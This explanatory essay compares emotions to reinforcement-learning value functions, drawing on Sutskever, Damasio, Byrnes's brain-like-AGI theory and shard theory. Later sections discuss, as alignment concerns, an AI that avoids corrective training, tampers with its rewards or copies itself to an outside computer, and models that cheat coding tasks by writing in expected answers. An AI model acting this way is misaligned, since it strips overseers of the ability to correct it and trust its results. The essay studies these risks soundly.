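# Emotions as a value function: what the analogy implies for building AI with robust motivation

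## What does it mean to say that emotions are a value function?

The term "value function" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The comparison of human emotions to a value function drew wide attention in November 2025, when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, discussed it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*. Sutskever suggested that emotions act somewhat like a value function, that evolution built them into people in a fairly simple form, and that their simplicity helps people cope in a world very unlike their ancestors'. The idea bears on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers want, because if a few crude signals guide people's behavior well, similar signals might do the same for a machine.

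### Reward and value

In this field, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings, acts on them and has a goal, such as a chess program, a robot or a gazelle. At each step, the agent receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the fixed rule that produces this number from what happens to the agent. In an animal, it corresponds roughly to the innate drives set by the genome, such as the aversion to pain. The value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation, thought or plan.

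*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, says in its opening chapter that rewards are somewhat like pleasure and pain, while values are more like a farsighted judgment of how pleased to be with one's situation. For example, suppose the reward in chess is 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. A player who blunders away the queen has received no bad reward, since the game is still going, but the value of the position has fallen sharply.

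In symbols, the value of a state s is the expected sum of later rewards, V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. An agent can learn V by comparing each estimate with the next one. After moving from state s to state s′ and receiving reward r, it computes the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The last term is what the agent expected before the step, and the first two together are what it expects after taking it. δ is positive when things went better than expected and negative when they went worse.

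If γ = 0.9 and a win worth 1 is three moves away, the present state is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the next move goes to plan, the agent reaches a state worth 0.9, and δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, so there is nothing to learn. If the agent blunders into a state worth only 0.2, then δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.81 = −0.63. The agent gets this strong negative signal right after the blunder, before any reward arrives and long before the task ends. It lowers its estimate of the earlier state by some fraction of 0.63 and, in many designs, becomes less likely to make that move again. All of this depends on 0.2 being about right, because an agent with bad estimates can penalize good moves just as quickly.

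Sutskever contrasted this with what he called the naive way of training reasoning models. The model takes perhaps hundreds of thousands of steps to produce a solution, and the training procedure then applies the solution's grade to every step. The model learns nothing until the solution is graded. With a value function, a model that abandons a line of proof after a thousand steps could learn immediately that starting down it was a poor choice.

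He played down this advantage, though, telling Patel that anything a value function can do can be done without one, "just more slowly". Sutton and Barto agree that value functions are not necessary. Evolutionary methods, for example, try out many fixed ways of behaving and keep variations on the best, without ever estimating a value. Sutskever also said that value functions did not play a very prominent part in current practice, and that models generalize far worse than people do. Both remarks describe AI in November 2025, and the field changes within months. His claim about emotions is about people and can be judged separately.

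### What Sutskever claimed

The subject came up when Sutskever recalled reading about a man who had lost his emotional processing to "a stroke or an accident". The man stayed articulate and did well on tests, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever wondered what this implied about the role of built-in emotions in making a person a workable agent. Patel then introduced the phrase "value function", which Sutskever accepted with the reservation that machine learning had no great analogy to offer.

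His considered claim was narrower than the slogan that emotions are a value function. He said the human value function may be "modulated by emotions in some important way that's hardcoded by evolution", which means emotions could affect the value function without being identical to it. He also left open whether a model might pick up the same thing from pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text.

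Patel remarked that emotions are impressively useful for things so simple. Sutskever answered that there is a tradeoff between complexity and robustness, in which complex mechanisms can be very useful but simple ones stay useful in more situations. People inherited most of their emotions from earlier mammals, with slight adjustments since, and because these emotions are simple, they still work in a world of offices and cities. He granted that hunger, if it counts as an emotion, misguides people where food is abundant, and that the otherwise "very, very robust" human value function fails in cases of addiction.

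Hunger does not fit the tradeoff well. It is one of the body's simplest signals, yet it is the one that went wrong when the environment changed. Simplicity alone therefore cannot explain why the other emotions still work. A signal must also keep leading people toward something worth having, which depends as much on their environment as on the signal.

### The patient and the card game

Sutskever did not name his patient, but the details resemble those of Elliot, whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio made famous in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot's brain damage came from a tumor the size of a small orange, rather than a stroke or an accident. Surgeons removed the tumor and the frontal lobe tissue it had damaged, much of it in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Afterwards Elliot still scored in the superior range on intelligence tests, but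 at work he could spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort a client's papers by date, size or relevance. He ignored his friends' warnings, went into business with a disreputable partner and lost all his savings. He described his ruin without any distress, which Damasio at first overlooked. Elliot said that subjects that had once stirred him no longer did, though he still had rare, brief flashes of anger. Given hypothetical social problems in the laboratory, he thought of as many solutions as healthy people did and considered the consequences more often, yet he had trouble choosing well in his own life.

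Damasio developed the somatic marker hypothesis from his work with such patients. It proposes that bodily reactions, or the brain's representations of them, mark options as good or bad and so help people decide. His group tested it with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 cards from four decks. Every card in two of the decks wins $100 of play money, and every card in the other two wins $50, but some cards also carry losses. On average, the player loses $25 per card from the $100 decks and gains $25 per card from the $50 decks. Healthy players gradually shift toward the $50 decks. Patients with ventromedial damage keep drawing from the $100 decks, including some who can say which decks are bad. Damasio's group also reported that healthy players began to choose well, and to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck, before they could explain what was wrong with the bad decks.

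That last finding drew the main challenge. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the original open-ended questions ("Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game") had missed much of what players knew. They gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire after the first 20 draws and again after every 10. Players who chose well could nearly always report facts about the decks that justified the choice, and their reports favored the best decks more reliably than their draws did. Good play could therefore be explained without unconscious bodily hints, although Maia and McClelland did not claim to have ruled them out. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that the new experiment had included no patients and no skin conductance measurements.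 *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (2023) later included such measurements and found no support for the hypothesis across several tests.

The patients' failure also has a rival explanation. The $100 decks look excellent at first, and one of them delivers a long run of wins before a single loss of $1,250. Maia and McClelland point to an experiment by Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah, who reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer had this early advantage. Patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as anyone else. They may have trouble dropping a preference for a deck once it starts losing money, even though they know that it has. In reinforcement learning terms, they would have updated their model of the decks but not the values that drive their choices. That would still be a fault in valuation,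 but a more specific one than a loss of feeling. This explanation doesn't fully fit Elliot, who did well on a card-sorting test that requires people to give up a rule that has been working.

The case that competent choice involves some kind of valuation is fairly good, but the case that bodily feelings provide it is weak. Neither supports the further idea that valuation makes a person's goals good. Elliot's answers to ethical questions were as conventional as those of the people testing him, but he could no longer run his life by them. His partner was disreputable even though the partner's emotions were presumably intact.

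The case also seems at odds with Sutskever's remark that a value function only saves time. Separating two uses of values eases the conflict. During training, values speed up learning, and an agent with unlimited attempts could learn without them. When the agent has to choose, they rank its options. A person has only one life to learn in and a few minutes to dress in the morning, so doing either "more slowly" can mean never finishing.

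### Reward, value, valence and pleasure

"Hardcoded by evolution" describes a reward function much better than a value function, which by definition an agent learns. Inborn emotional responses, such as a newborn's aversion to pain, look like reward. When an adult dreads opening a letter from the tax office, the feeling predicts trouble that has not yet come. No gene refers to tax offices, so the adult must have learned this response, and acquired gut feelings of this kind look like value.

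Sutskever used "value function" for both inborn emotions and learned judgments. He applied it to the emotions that people share with other mammals, but his example of the human value function was a teenager learning to drive, who can tell immediately how badly it is going without a teacher's feedback. That sense must be largely learned, since our ancestors didn't drive, though it may build on inborn fears. Patel noticed the difficulty later in the interview, when he said he did not know whether "value function" or "reward function" was the more accurate name for ancient emotions that still guide modern people.

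Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, avoids the dilemma with a different term. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, he defines valence as the brain signal that marks a thought as worth pursuing or dropping. A thought with positive valence persists and may lead to action, while the brain discards a thought with negative valence and looks for another. Byrnes calls this signal a "funny mixture" of the two functions. Inborn circuits can set it directly, as when pain makes it negative. It can also depend on what a person expects to happen, as when the idea of walking to the shop appeals to a hungry person because they will get candy there. Valence attaches to thoughts rather than activities, so "Keeping my New Year's resolution" may have positive valence and "going to the cold, smelly gym" negative valence, even though both describe the same trip.

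Valence differs from pleasure too. Byrnes gives the example of someone who is cold and goes upstairs for a sweater. The climb is no fun, but the thought of getting the sweater is motivating enough to produce it. The same errand can be used to tell all four terms apart:

| Term | Meaning | On the way to the sweater |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The score that a fixed rule gives to what happens | Cold scores badly, warmth scores well |
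| Value | A learned estimate of the reward to come | Past winters have taught that a sweater ends the cold |
| Valence | The signal that keeps or drops the current thought | "I'm getting a sweater" stays in mind, so the person climbs the stairs |
| Pleasure | How good the present state feels | Little on the stairs, more once the sweater is on |

An emotion is more than any of these. The philosopher Peter Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, summarizes the science with the example of meeting a bear. The brain appraises the animal as dangerous, and this appraisal speeds up the heart, releases stress hormones, prepares the muscles to run or freeze, and gives the experience negative valence, all at once. The urge to flee comes directly from the appraisal, not through the valence. Valence helps people choose between imagined futures, draws their attention to what matters and drives learning. In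 learning, it acts as the reward r in the temporal-difference formula. The brain compares the valence of an outcome with the valence it expected, and if the outcome feels better than expected, a separate error signal raises the value the brain gives to outcomes of that kind.

This complicates the claim that emotions are simple. A value function returns one number for each state, and fear does much more than that. Fear can depend on beliefs, not just fixed triggers. Carruthers notes that jumping out of an aircraft can be terrifying or merely exhilarating, depending on whether the jumper believes the parachute works. People also tell shame from guilt and envy from jealousy, which takes a detailed understanding of other people. Sutskever claimed only that emotions are simple compared with what people learn, which is easier to defend for valence than for emotions as a whole. Almost any animal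 that can learn what is good or bad for it seems to have valence, and Carruthers includes snails. People may well build complex emotions such as grief and pride on a simple inborn signal.

Whether emotions are compared to a reward function or a value function matters because the two are made differently. Designers write an AI's reward function, or at least choose the grader that supplies the rewards, while the agent learns its value function from experience. "Give the AI something like emotions" could therefore mean choosing a small set of built-in signals, which the designers can read and debate before training starts. Sutskever's hope that one could map out human emotions in an understandable way fits this proposal. It could also mean training a better judge of progress. That makes the agent more capable but doesn't change the aims set by its rewards, because a value function only estimates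 reward. For example, an agent rewarded for clicks would use a better value function to get more clicks.

The first proposal is more interesting for alignment but harder to carry out. Sutskever ran into this difficulty when he puzzled over how a genome could specify a desire for good social standing, which the body has no sensor to detect.

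## How can evolution make an animal care about things its genes cannot describe?

Sutskever could easily imagine how genes make an animal want food that smells good. The nose has sensors for the chemicals in a smell, and genes can specify a connection from those sensors to the neurons that release dopamine, which the brain uses to learn from reward. To notice that a colleague no longer respects them, people must combine words, tone of voice and past events, which takes a large part of the brain. Yet Sutskever told Patel that people care about their social standing very reliably, including many with serious emotional problems, and that this desire seems to have evolved quickly.

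Sutskever guessed that genes might specify a location in the brain and make activity there rewarding, but he then rejected the idea. It could work in most people because neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, connect mostly to their neighbors, so the region for a given task forms in about the same place. But some children lose half of their brain to surgery, and the regions that would have formed in the missing half develop in the other half, away from the locations the genes would specify. He knew of no satisfying alternative.

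Byrnes had been stuck on the same problem since 2019. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he imagines an acquaintance, Rita, making a political remark that implies he is stupid. Some pattern of active neurons in his brain represents the insult. The neurons involved depend on everything he has learned, so no gene can specify them. Learning alone doesn't explain why the remark hurts, because a learning algorithm needs a signal to correct it, and that signal must come from somewhere.

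### Two subsystems, each with its own senses

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems, based on whether they learn their content during life. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex and the amygdala. Its output is useless at first and improves with experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and issues rewards, reflexes and hormones. On this view, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status largely because their Steering Subsystems reward different things.

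Each subsystem processes the senses separately. For vision, the Learning Subsystem has the visual cortex and the Steering Subsystem has the superior colliculus, a small structure in the midbrain. Byrnes argues in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* that this duplication is necessary. Mice have an inborn circuit that makes them run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which often means that a bird is attacking. Genes could not build this circuit from the visual cortex, because nobody can predict which of its neurons will come to represent such shapes. Genes can build a crude detector in the brainstem, where the wiring is fixed. Animals also need a learning system, since no species could evolve a detector for the smell of one particular tree.

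Hardwired detectors can be crude. Lorenzi and Vallortigara (2021) describe gray mouse lemurs that avoid looking at two dots side by side but not at squares, and wild house mice that escape a mild shock faster when they see two yellow spots of light. Both patterns resemble a predator's eyes, but an animal could react to them without any concept of a predator.

The division resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory in which newer layers sit on top of an old reptilian brain. Byrnes rejects that theory too, pointing out that the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all the supposed layers. He thinks they also had simpler forms of both subsystems.

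### From a flinch to the word "spider"

Thought assessors connect the two subsystems. Each is a learned predictor of one Steering Subsystem signal and takes the current thought as its input. Byrnes suspects that the brain has hundreds or thousands of them. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now runs the organization Convergent Research, explained the process to Patel in *Adam Marblestone*, using a spider:

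1. Something small and dark skitters toward a person. The superior colliculus detects it, and the Steering Subsystem produces a flinch and a negative reward. None of this requires the concept of a spider.
2. A thought assessor, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch from the activity of many other neurons. Neurons that help the prediction gain influence over it, and the rest lose influence.
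3. The neurons that represent spiders turn out to be helpful. They are also active when the person reads about spiders or hears the word.
4. Someone says, "There's a spider on your back." The hardwired detector has nothing to detect, but the thought assessor predicts a flinch. Its output travels along a genetically specified connection to the Steering Subsystem, which can then react as if the spider were in view.

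The genes specify which signal to predict and where to send the prediction, while the relevant neurons are found through learning. This could also work for the children in Sutskever's counterexample, because their surgery leaves the brainstem in place and a thought assessor could learn to use a concept wherever in the cortex it forms.

A simplified formula shows what could go wrong. Let x₁ be 1 when a spider is in view and x₂ be 1 when the person is thinking of spiders, with both 0 otherwise. The thought assessor predicts p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the weights w₁ and w₂ start at 0. It then compares p with the actual signal s, which is 1 for a flinch, and corrects each weight:

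Δwᵢ = η(s − p)xᵢ

The learning rate η sets the size of the correction. With η = 0.5, one frightening encounter raises both weights to 0.5, so just mentioning a spider now gives p = 0.5, a half-strength alarm. But if no spider appears, s = 0 and the next correction cuts w₂ to 0.25. After a few more such conversations, the word would cause almost no alarm.

Byrnes thinks the brain often avoids this because the Steering Subsystem accepts the prediction as if it were the signal, so s equals p, the error is 0 and the fear stays. The same mechanism can preserve a mistaken fear. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he notes that someone may still fear harmless garden spiders after thousands of encounters, and may need carefully designed exposure therapy to get over it.

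### Generalization upstream and downstream of reward

*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) uses the spider example to distinguish two ways a reaction can extend to new situations. In generalization upstream of the reward signal, the thought assessor responds to the idea of an unseen spider, so the person receives a real negative reward just for thinking of it. In generalization downstream of the signal, the value function treats a new situation like an old one that led to reward or punishment.

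Suppose people had only the downstream kind. Someone who had been frightened by a visible spider would at first dread a hidden one too, because the situations are similar. But no punishment would arrive while the spider stayed hidden, which is better than expected, so the temporal-difference error would be positive and the dread would fade. Byrnes jokes that people could then make themselves feel better by closing their eyes.

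The joke overstates the problem, because a hidden spider may well reappear and a value function can learn to expect that. Downstream generalization fails completely only when no punishment ever follows, as when someone cheats a friend who will never find out. Compassion is therefore a better test of the theory than fear.

### Caring about someone who is absent

Byrnes proposes that the human brainstem has crude detectors for faces, voices and human touch, which together signal that a person is present. A thought assessor learns to predict this signal, so thinking about an absent friend can also trigger it. The assessor keeps working when no one is there, but it updates only while the hardwired detectors are responding to someone. People therefore learn what a person is when they are with others, and time alone does not teach them that absent people don't count.

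Imprinting in geese may be a simpler case of paused learning. About 13 to 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a suitable object, normally its mother but sometimes a boot or a box, and follows it from then on. Byrnes suggests that a thought assessor learns to recognize the object during this period and never updates again. He says he has not read the research on imprinting deeply and offers this only as a plausible sketch.

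Byrnes gives an example involving aliens so far away that nothing they do can ever affect us. On the first day, an all-powerful being called Omega offers you a button that would put an annoying speck of dust in one alien's eye and save 100,000 people from contracting HIV. Byrnes would press it. The offers get worse each day, and by the tenth the button would vaporize a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for your spouse, and nobody would ever know. Byrnes would refuse, and he expects other people would too.

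An agent rewarded only for outward results would have learned from the earlier offers that pressing the button brings a reward. Byrnes proposes that thinking of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant, as real a punishment as stubbing a toe. The aliens may have no faces and communicate by gurgling, so they would never trigger the hardwired detectors. But the thought assessor has learned to respond to the idea of a suffering person, and the aliens are similar enough to trigger that response. Since no person is present, the assessor does not unlearn it.

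The example shows that compassion can extend to absent people, but the mechanism does not ensure that it goes to those who deserve it. For most of history, people tolerated the suffering of slaves they saw every day. Byrnes's theory allows for this, because sympathy with someone in pain is unpleasant, and people can escape the feeling by looking away or by seeing the victim as an enemy or as less than human. Sympathy can also extend too far, for instance to teddy bears.

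Ordinary reward learning may also create some concern for others. The University of Southern California's Dornsife College reported an experiment in which people came to care more about someone whose happiness had been linked to their own rewards, and the effect continued after the rewards stopped. On Byrnes's account, it should eventually fade unless an innate drive supports it, but testing that might take years.

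### From compassion to social standing

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes suggests that one circuit makes us care both about people and about what they think of us. Suppose Zoe makes eye contact with you. Your brainstem detects her face, directs your attention to her and briefly turns it away from your own bodily sensations. If you are thinking about pleasure at that moment, it is probably the pleasure Zoe seems to feel. A thought assessor that learned to recognize your own pleasure responds to hers too. Your Steering Subsystem now has two simple signals, one for a person and one for pleasure. When both are active, it issues a reward if you regard Zoe as a friend and a punishment if you regard her as an enemy.

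When Zoe makes eye contact, she is usually thinking about you. The circuit therefore tends to reward you when she seems pleased with you, and you come to want her admiration without any gene having to define social standing. Marblestone gave the example of feeling ashamed because he imagined the AI researcher Yann LeCun hearing him explain LeCun's ideas badly. Evolution could have produced the signals that eventually made LeCun's disapproval hurt, even without any genes specific to him or to podcasts.

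### Evidence, conjecture and dispute

Marblestone told Patel that Byrnes essentially has an answer to Sutskever's question. He also called the work "very speculative" and said it was hard to name the exact next experiment. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he wrote that the details of the theory are far from validated.

The evidence for hardwired social circuits is fairly strong. Marblestone's essay cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact afterwards. It also cites a 2023 survey of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate number of the brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that genes wire many specialized circuits there, while the cortex repeats a more general design.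 The survey doesn't show how many of these circuits produce reward signals, because the same regions also control functions such as breathing and body temperature.

Other animals have mechanisms that resemble parts of the theory. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning center called the mushroom body. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the bird's memory of its tutor's song, so a reward can depend on something an animal has learned. The brain suppresses these error signals when the bird sings to a mate, so it can pause correction in some situations. These findings do not show that people have a thought assessor for the presence of other people.

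Byrnes is confident about the two subsystems, the hardwired detectors and the learned predictors, but he calls the circuit for compassion and admiration much more speculative. He does not know where in the brain the signal for a person is, or how the brain would set a learning rate to zero. Rats will free trapped companions they are friendly toward, but he acknowledges that this doesn't require his circuit, because they might simply find a companion's happy squeak rewarding.

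Researchers also disagree about how infants come to notice faces. Byrnes cites John Morton and Mark Johnson, who proposed in 1991 that a mechanism outside the cortex draws newborns' attention to faces. *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas* (2018) discusses other possible influences on the brain's face regions, including the pleasure infants take in social interaction and an early bias in the visual cortex toward certain simple shapes.

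Researchers also have a more basic disagreement about whether the cortex learns its concepts from scratch. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants are born with systems for representing objects and other agents. If she is right, genes might connect some drives directly to inborn concepts, and we would need thought assessors to explain less. Byrnes concedes that rejecting learning from scratch is one possible response to the puzzle, but he doesn't think it is the right one.

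### Did evolution succeed?

Patel wondered whether the continuing power of ancient emotions is "an example of alignment success". He imagined the brainstem driving people to seek successful mates, while the cortex works out what success means in the modern world. In this picture, the simpler part of the brain keeps its influence over the more intelligent part without understanding what success means.

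The result looks much worse when judged by genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of their genes people pass on. Contraception lets people satisfy a sexual drive while preventing the births that made the drive advantageous. Overeating, the failure Sutskever himself granted, is another example. Natural selection favored fitness alone, yet people did not come to pursue fitness as a goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, concluded from this in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that training an AI on one objective may not make it pursue that objective.

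Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with Alex Turner, replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that evolution is a poor model of AI training. Evolution selects genomes, which specify a brain's reward system and learning rules but not what it learns, so each generation has to learn almost everything again. AI training adjusts the learned system directly, which gives developers much closer control. Pope also objects to treating modern people as if they had learned their values in the ancestral world and carried them into a new one. People who love ice cream have eaten it and found it rewarding. They learned from different experiences than their ancestors did, so their tastes don't show a fixed set of values failing in a new environment.

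This reply weakens Patel's optimistic lesson as much as the pessimistic one, because if evolution is too unlike AI training for its failures to count, its successes can't count for much either. A person's lifetime of learning from hardwired rewards is closer to AI training, and fitness plays no direct part in it. As Marblestone points out in Asterisk, a reward for reproducing would come far too late to guide a young animal, so evolution provided intermediate rewards for things like food, warmth and play.

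Whether evolution succeeded therefore depends on the goal we judge it by. If the goal was to make people want to spread their genes, it failed, since hardly anyone wants that. If the goal was to produce many descendants, it has succeeded so far, with more than eight billion people alive, though in more than half of all countries women now have too few children to replace the population. If the goal was to make people pursue food, sex and status, it succeeded very well, even when people overeat.

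Evolution had no aim, so we don't have to choose between these standards. People who use contraception are not making a mistake just because natural selection would have favored more births. An AI's designers do have an aim, and the reward function is only their attempt to express it. Their system could pursue its rewards as faithfully as people pursue sugar and still not do what they wanted.

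## Are a person's values the inborn drives or something learned from them?

People reliably seek out sugar, but they turn down other rewards. Most adults know that heroin produces intense pleasure and still don't want to try it, which would be odd if they simply valued whatever their brains reward.

The philosopher de Font Reaulx describes two requirements for whatever plays the role of reward in people. It has to be simple enough to correspond to innate signals, because people learn from it, and it should be what people are ultimately trying to achieve. One thing can hardly meet both. For example, a sweet taste is simple enough, but few people live for it, and a good marriage, which is worth living for, is too complex for genes to specify.

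According to shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope set out in 2022, reward trains people but is not what they want. Their values are the habits of thought that this training produces, and most of these values concern things in the world, such as juice, dogs or friends.

### How a child comes to want juice

Turner and Pope make three assumptions about the brain. The first, which they share with Byrnes, is that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch. The second is that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and think next, and builds a model of the world by correcting its mistakes. The third is that a hardwired reward system makes the thoughts and actions that led to a reward more likely in similar situations. They consider all three fairly mainstream, although nativists such as Spelke would dispute the first.

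Suppose a baby's genes build a circuit that rewards the taste of sugar when she is hungry. She happens to grab a pouch of apple juice and takes a sip. The reward strengthens the habit that produced the movement, which is roughly "if there's a juice pouch in front of me, reach for it". At this stage she only reacts to what she sees.

Later she has a simple model of the room and can know that juice is behind her. One day she happens to turn around, sees the pouch and drinks. The reward also strengthens her tendency to turn around when she believes juice is behind her. After many such episodes, her juice habits draw on everything she knows about the world, and she can plan a trip to the kitchen.

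Turner and Pope call this collection of habits a juice shard. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is most active in situations like the ones where rewards strengthened it. They compare decision-making to an auction in which each active shard bids for or against a plan. They do not think of shards as little people in the head, and they estimate that most shards pursue goals only in the sense that a thermostat does.

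The theory depends on which thoughts the reward strengthened. The baby was thinking about juice and knew nothing about a sugar circuit, so the reward strengthened her thoughts about juice. Suppose that years later someone offers to put a wire in her brain to stimulate the circuit directly, which is known as wireheading. Even if she fully believes it would work, she expects that she would drink less juice with the wire in place, so her juice shard counts against the plan.

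### Why reward need not become the goal

The mathematics of a common training method shows what Turner has in mind. In its simplest form, a policy-gradient algorithm changes a network's adjustable weights θ after each action:

Δθ = αR ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the network chooses action a in situation s, and ∇ gives the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The reward R and the step size α determine how far to move them. A reward of 2 moves the weights twice as far as a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged. The formula does not require the network to have any notion of R or to want it.

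Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The presses strengthen its habits of spotting trash and picking it up. When the robot later discovers that the button controls its training, it still has no established habit of seeking button presses. It may even avoid the button, because pressing it would change the robot so that it collects less trash.

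Some well-known theorems seem to contradict this. They guarantee that, under certain conditions, a learning agent ends up behaving in whatever way earns the most reward. For example, if a drug worth 1,000 units of reward is 200 steps away, and γ, the discount from the value formula, is 0.99, then going to get the drug is worth 1,000 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 134. An agent with perfect value estimates would set off for it at once, even if a dinner worth 10 were next door. Turner objects that such theorems assume far more exploration than any real agent can do. A robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself, and a person who has never taken the drug has not learned to value it at 134.

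The writer Gwern Branwen disagrees, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. This objection prompted the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, and it is strongest when applied to agents that plan. An agent that understands where its reward comes from and ranks its plans by predicted reward can pursue the drug without ever having tried it. Turner's argument was mainly about algorithms that do not plan in this way.

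Turner has since withdrawn part of his argument. In 2022 he assumed that an AI would acquire other goals before it learned what reward was, as children do. But language models have read about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before their reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still predicts that ordinary training will not make reward itself a model's main goal. He notes that when models cheat on coding tasks, they usually write in the expected answers and leave the reward mechanism alone.

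### Refusing the drug

Byrnes also thinks that learned values can override the reward that shaped them, and addictive drugs are his clearest example. The brain's reward function would score the drug highly, but people decide whether to take it using their learned value function, which may rate the plan as terrible because they expect addiction to ruin their lives. Some people even change what their brains will reward to match what they already value. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the opioids' effect.

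This resistance is strongest before the first dose. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, reports that he is mostly indifferent to the thought of taking it, even though he knows the feelings would be intense. He suggests that direct experience changes the brain's valuations much more than hearsay does, so people become addicted to cocaine by using it rather than by reading about it.

Shard theory explains a milder precaution in a similar way. Some shoppers avoid the sweets aisle because they know they will be tempted there. According to the theory, seeing sweets activates a shard that is inactive elsewhere, and the shopper's other shards can lead them to plan around it. Someone with one fixed ranking of sweets against health would not need this precaution, because they could walk down the aisle and still choose according to that ranking.

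For the person, all of this is self-control. An AI's designer has reason to be alarmed by it, because in the comparison the designer wrote the reward function. Designers normally correct a system by changing what they reward. A system that foresees the effect of those rewards could avoid the experiences that would change it, or tamper with the rewards, and it would see this as self-control, much as the alcoholic sees taking disulfiram. Some corrections would also come too late, because penalizing a system after it has copied itself to an outside computer does not remove the copy.

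### How much do the drives settle?

Turner and Byrnes agree that crude inborn rewards train a brain that learns its own concepts, and that the resulting adult does not simply maximize reward. They disagree about how much is inborn. Turner argued in 2022 that genes cannot specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death, family or a rival's higher status. He and Pope therefore suggest that concern for children might begin with a simple reward for seeing smiles. If an adult helps a lost child and the child smiles, the reward would strengthen the adult's habit of looking out for children.

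In Byrnes's theory, thought assessors let the drives respond to thoughts throughout life, so the idea of a suffering friend is unpleasant every time it occurs. Turner now finds this somewhat more plausible than he used to. In October 2024, he raised his estimate of the chance that genes gain access to several interesting kinds of thought from 3% to 30% because of gradient routing, a technique that steers what an artificial network learns into a chosen part of it. If engineers can do that, evolution might have found something similar.

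*The heritability of human values* uses evidence from behavior genetics to criticize shard theory. About half of the variation in personality traits is heritable, and political attitudes are partly heritable too. Turner replies that mathematical ability also appears to be heritable, although evolution is unlikely to have hardcoded it. Genes might instead affect how a region of the brain learns. Byrnes's more direct explanation is that people are born with the same drives in different strengths. Neither explanation requires genes to specify adult values. One participant in the discussion guessed that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing an adult's desires would take millions or billions.

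Byrnes and Turner also differ on how stable learned values are. Byrnes expects learning to keep pulling desires toward whatever the drives reward, except where the brain pauses the updates. Turner expects a sufficiently thoughtful agent to notice that pull and protect itself from it. Both happen in people, since some former smokers never touch another cigarette, while others smoke one and go back to a pack a day.

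### Which values survive reflection?

Shard theory can account for many familiar inconsistencies in how people act. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few would send the same amount of money to save a child far away. Turner and Pope explain this by suggesting that people were mostly rewarded for kindness face to face. But such histories of reward are easy to make up. Turner and Pope said the theory should rule out people becoming timid near tall sunflowers, and a reader soon suggested a history of rewards that might produce that timidity. When another reader asked how simple rewards lead to romantic jealousy, Turner answered that he didn't know.

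In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compared the theory with research on learning. Like research on conditioning, the theory emphasizes context, but it neglects top-down influences that may make values less tied to particular situations. For example, someone might read an argument about animal suffering and give up meat in every setting, without a separate reward in each. Turner and Pope acknowledged that their account did not yet cover moral reasoning or values that people absorb from their culture.

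For AI, the most serious objection is that an agent may not keep the values it was trained to have once it examines its own shards. Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) sketches how one might train an AI to care about diamonds by giving it increasingly difficult tasks, from walking to solving mazes, that each end with a diamond and a reward. Nate Soares, in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, replied that the AI would also pick up many other goals, such as being near glittering things or understanding the world. He argued that diamonds would have no particular advantage once the AI began to resolve conflicts between its goals. Soares compares this to a person who loves mocking a rival group and feels slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is much stronger than the unease, but it may not be what remains after the person has thought it over.

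Turner answered that an agent whose decisions depend mainly on diamonds would reject any change to its goals that led to fewer diamonds. He argued that the pleasure of mockery is vulnerable because it conflicts with other strong values, such as kindness, that are active when people reflect. Wishes for diamonds and staples compete only for materials, so an agent could divide its resources between them. He added that he was not trying to build an AI that cared about diamonds alone, which he considers extremely hard, and that Soares's worry was still plausible.

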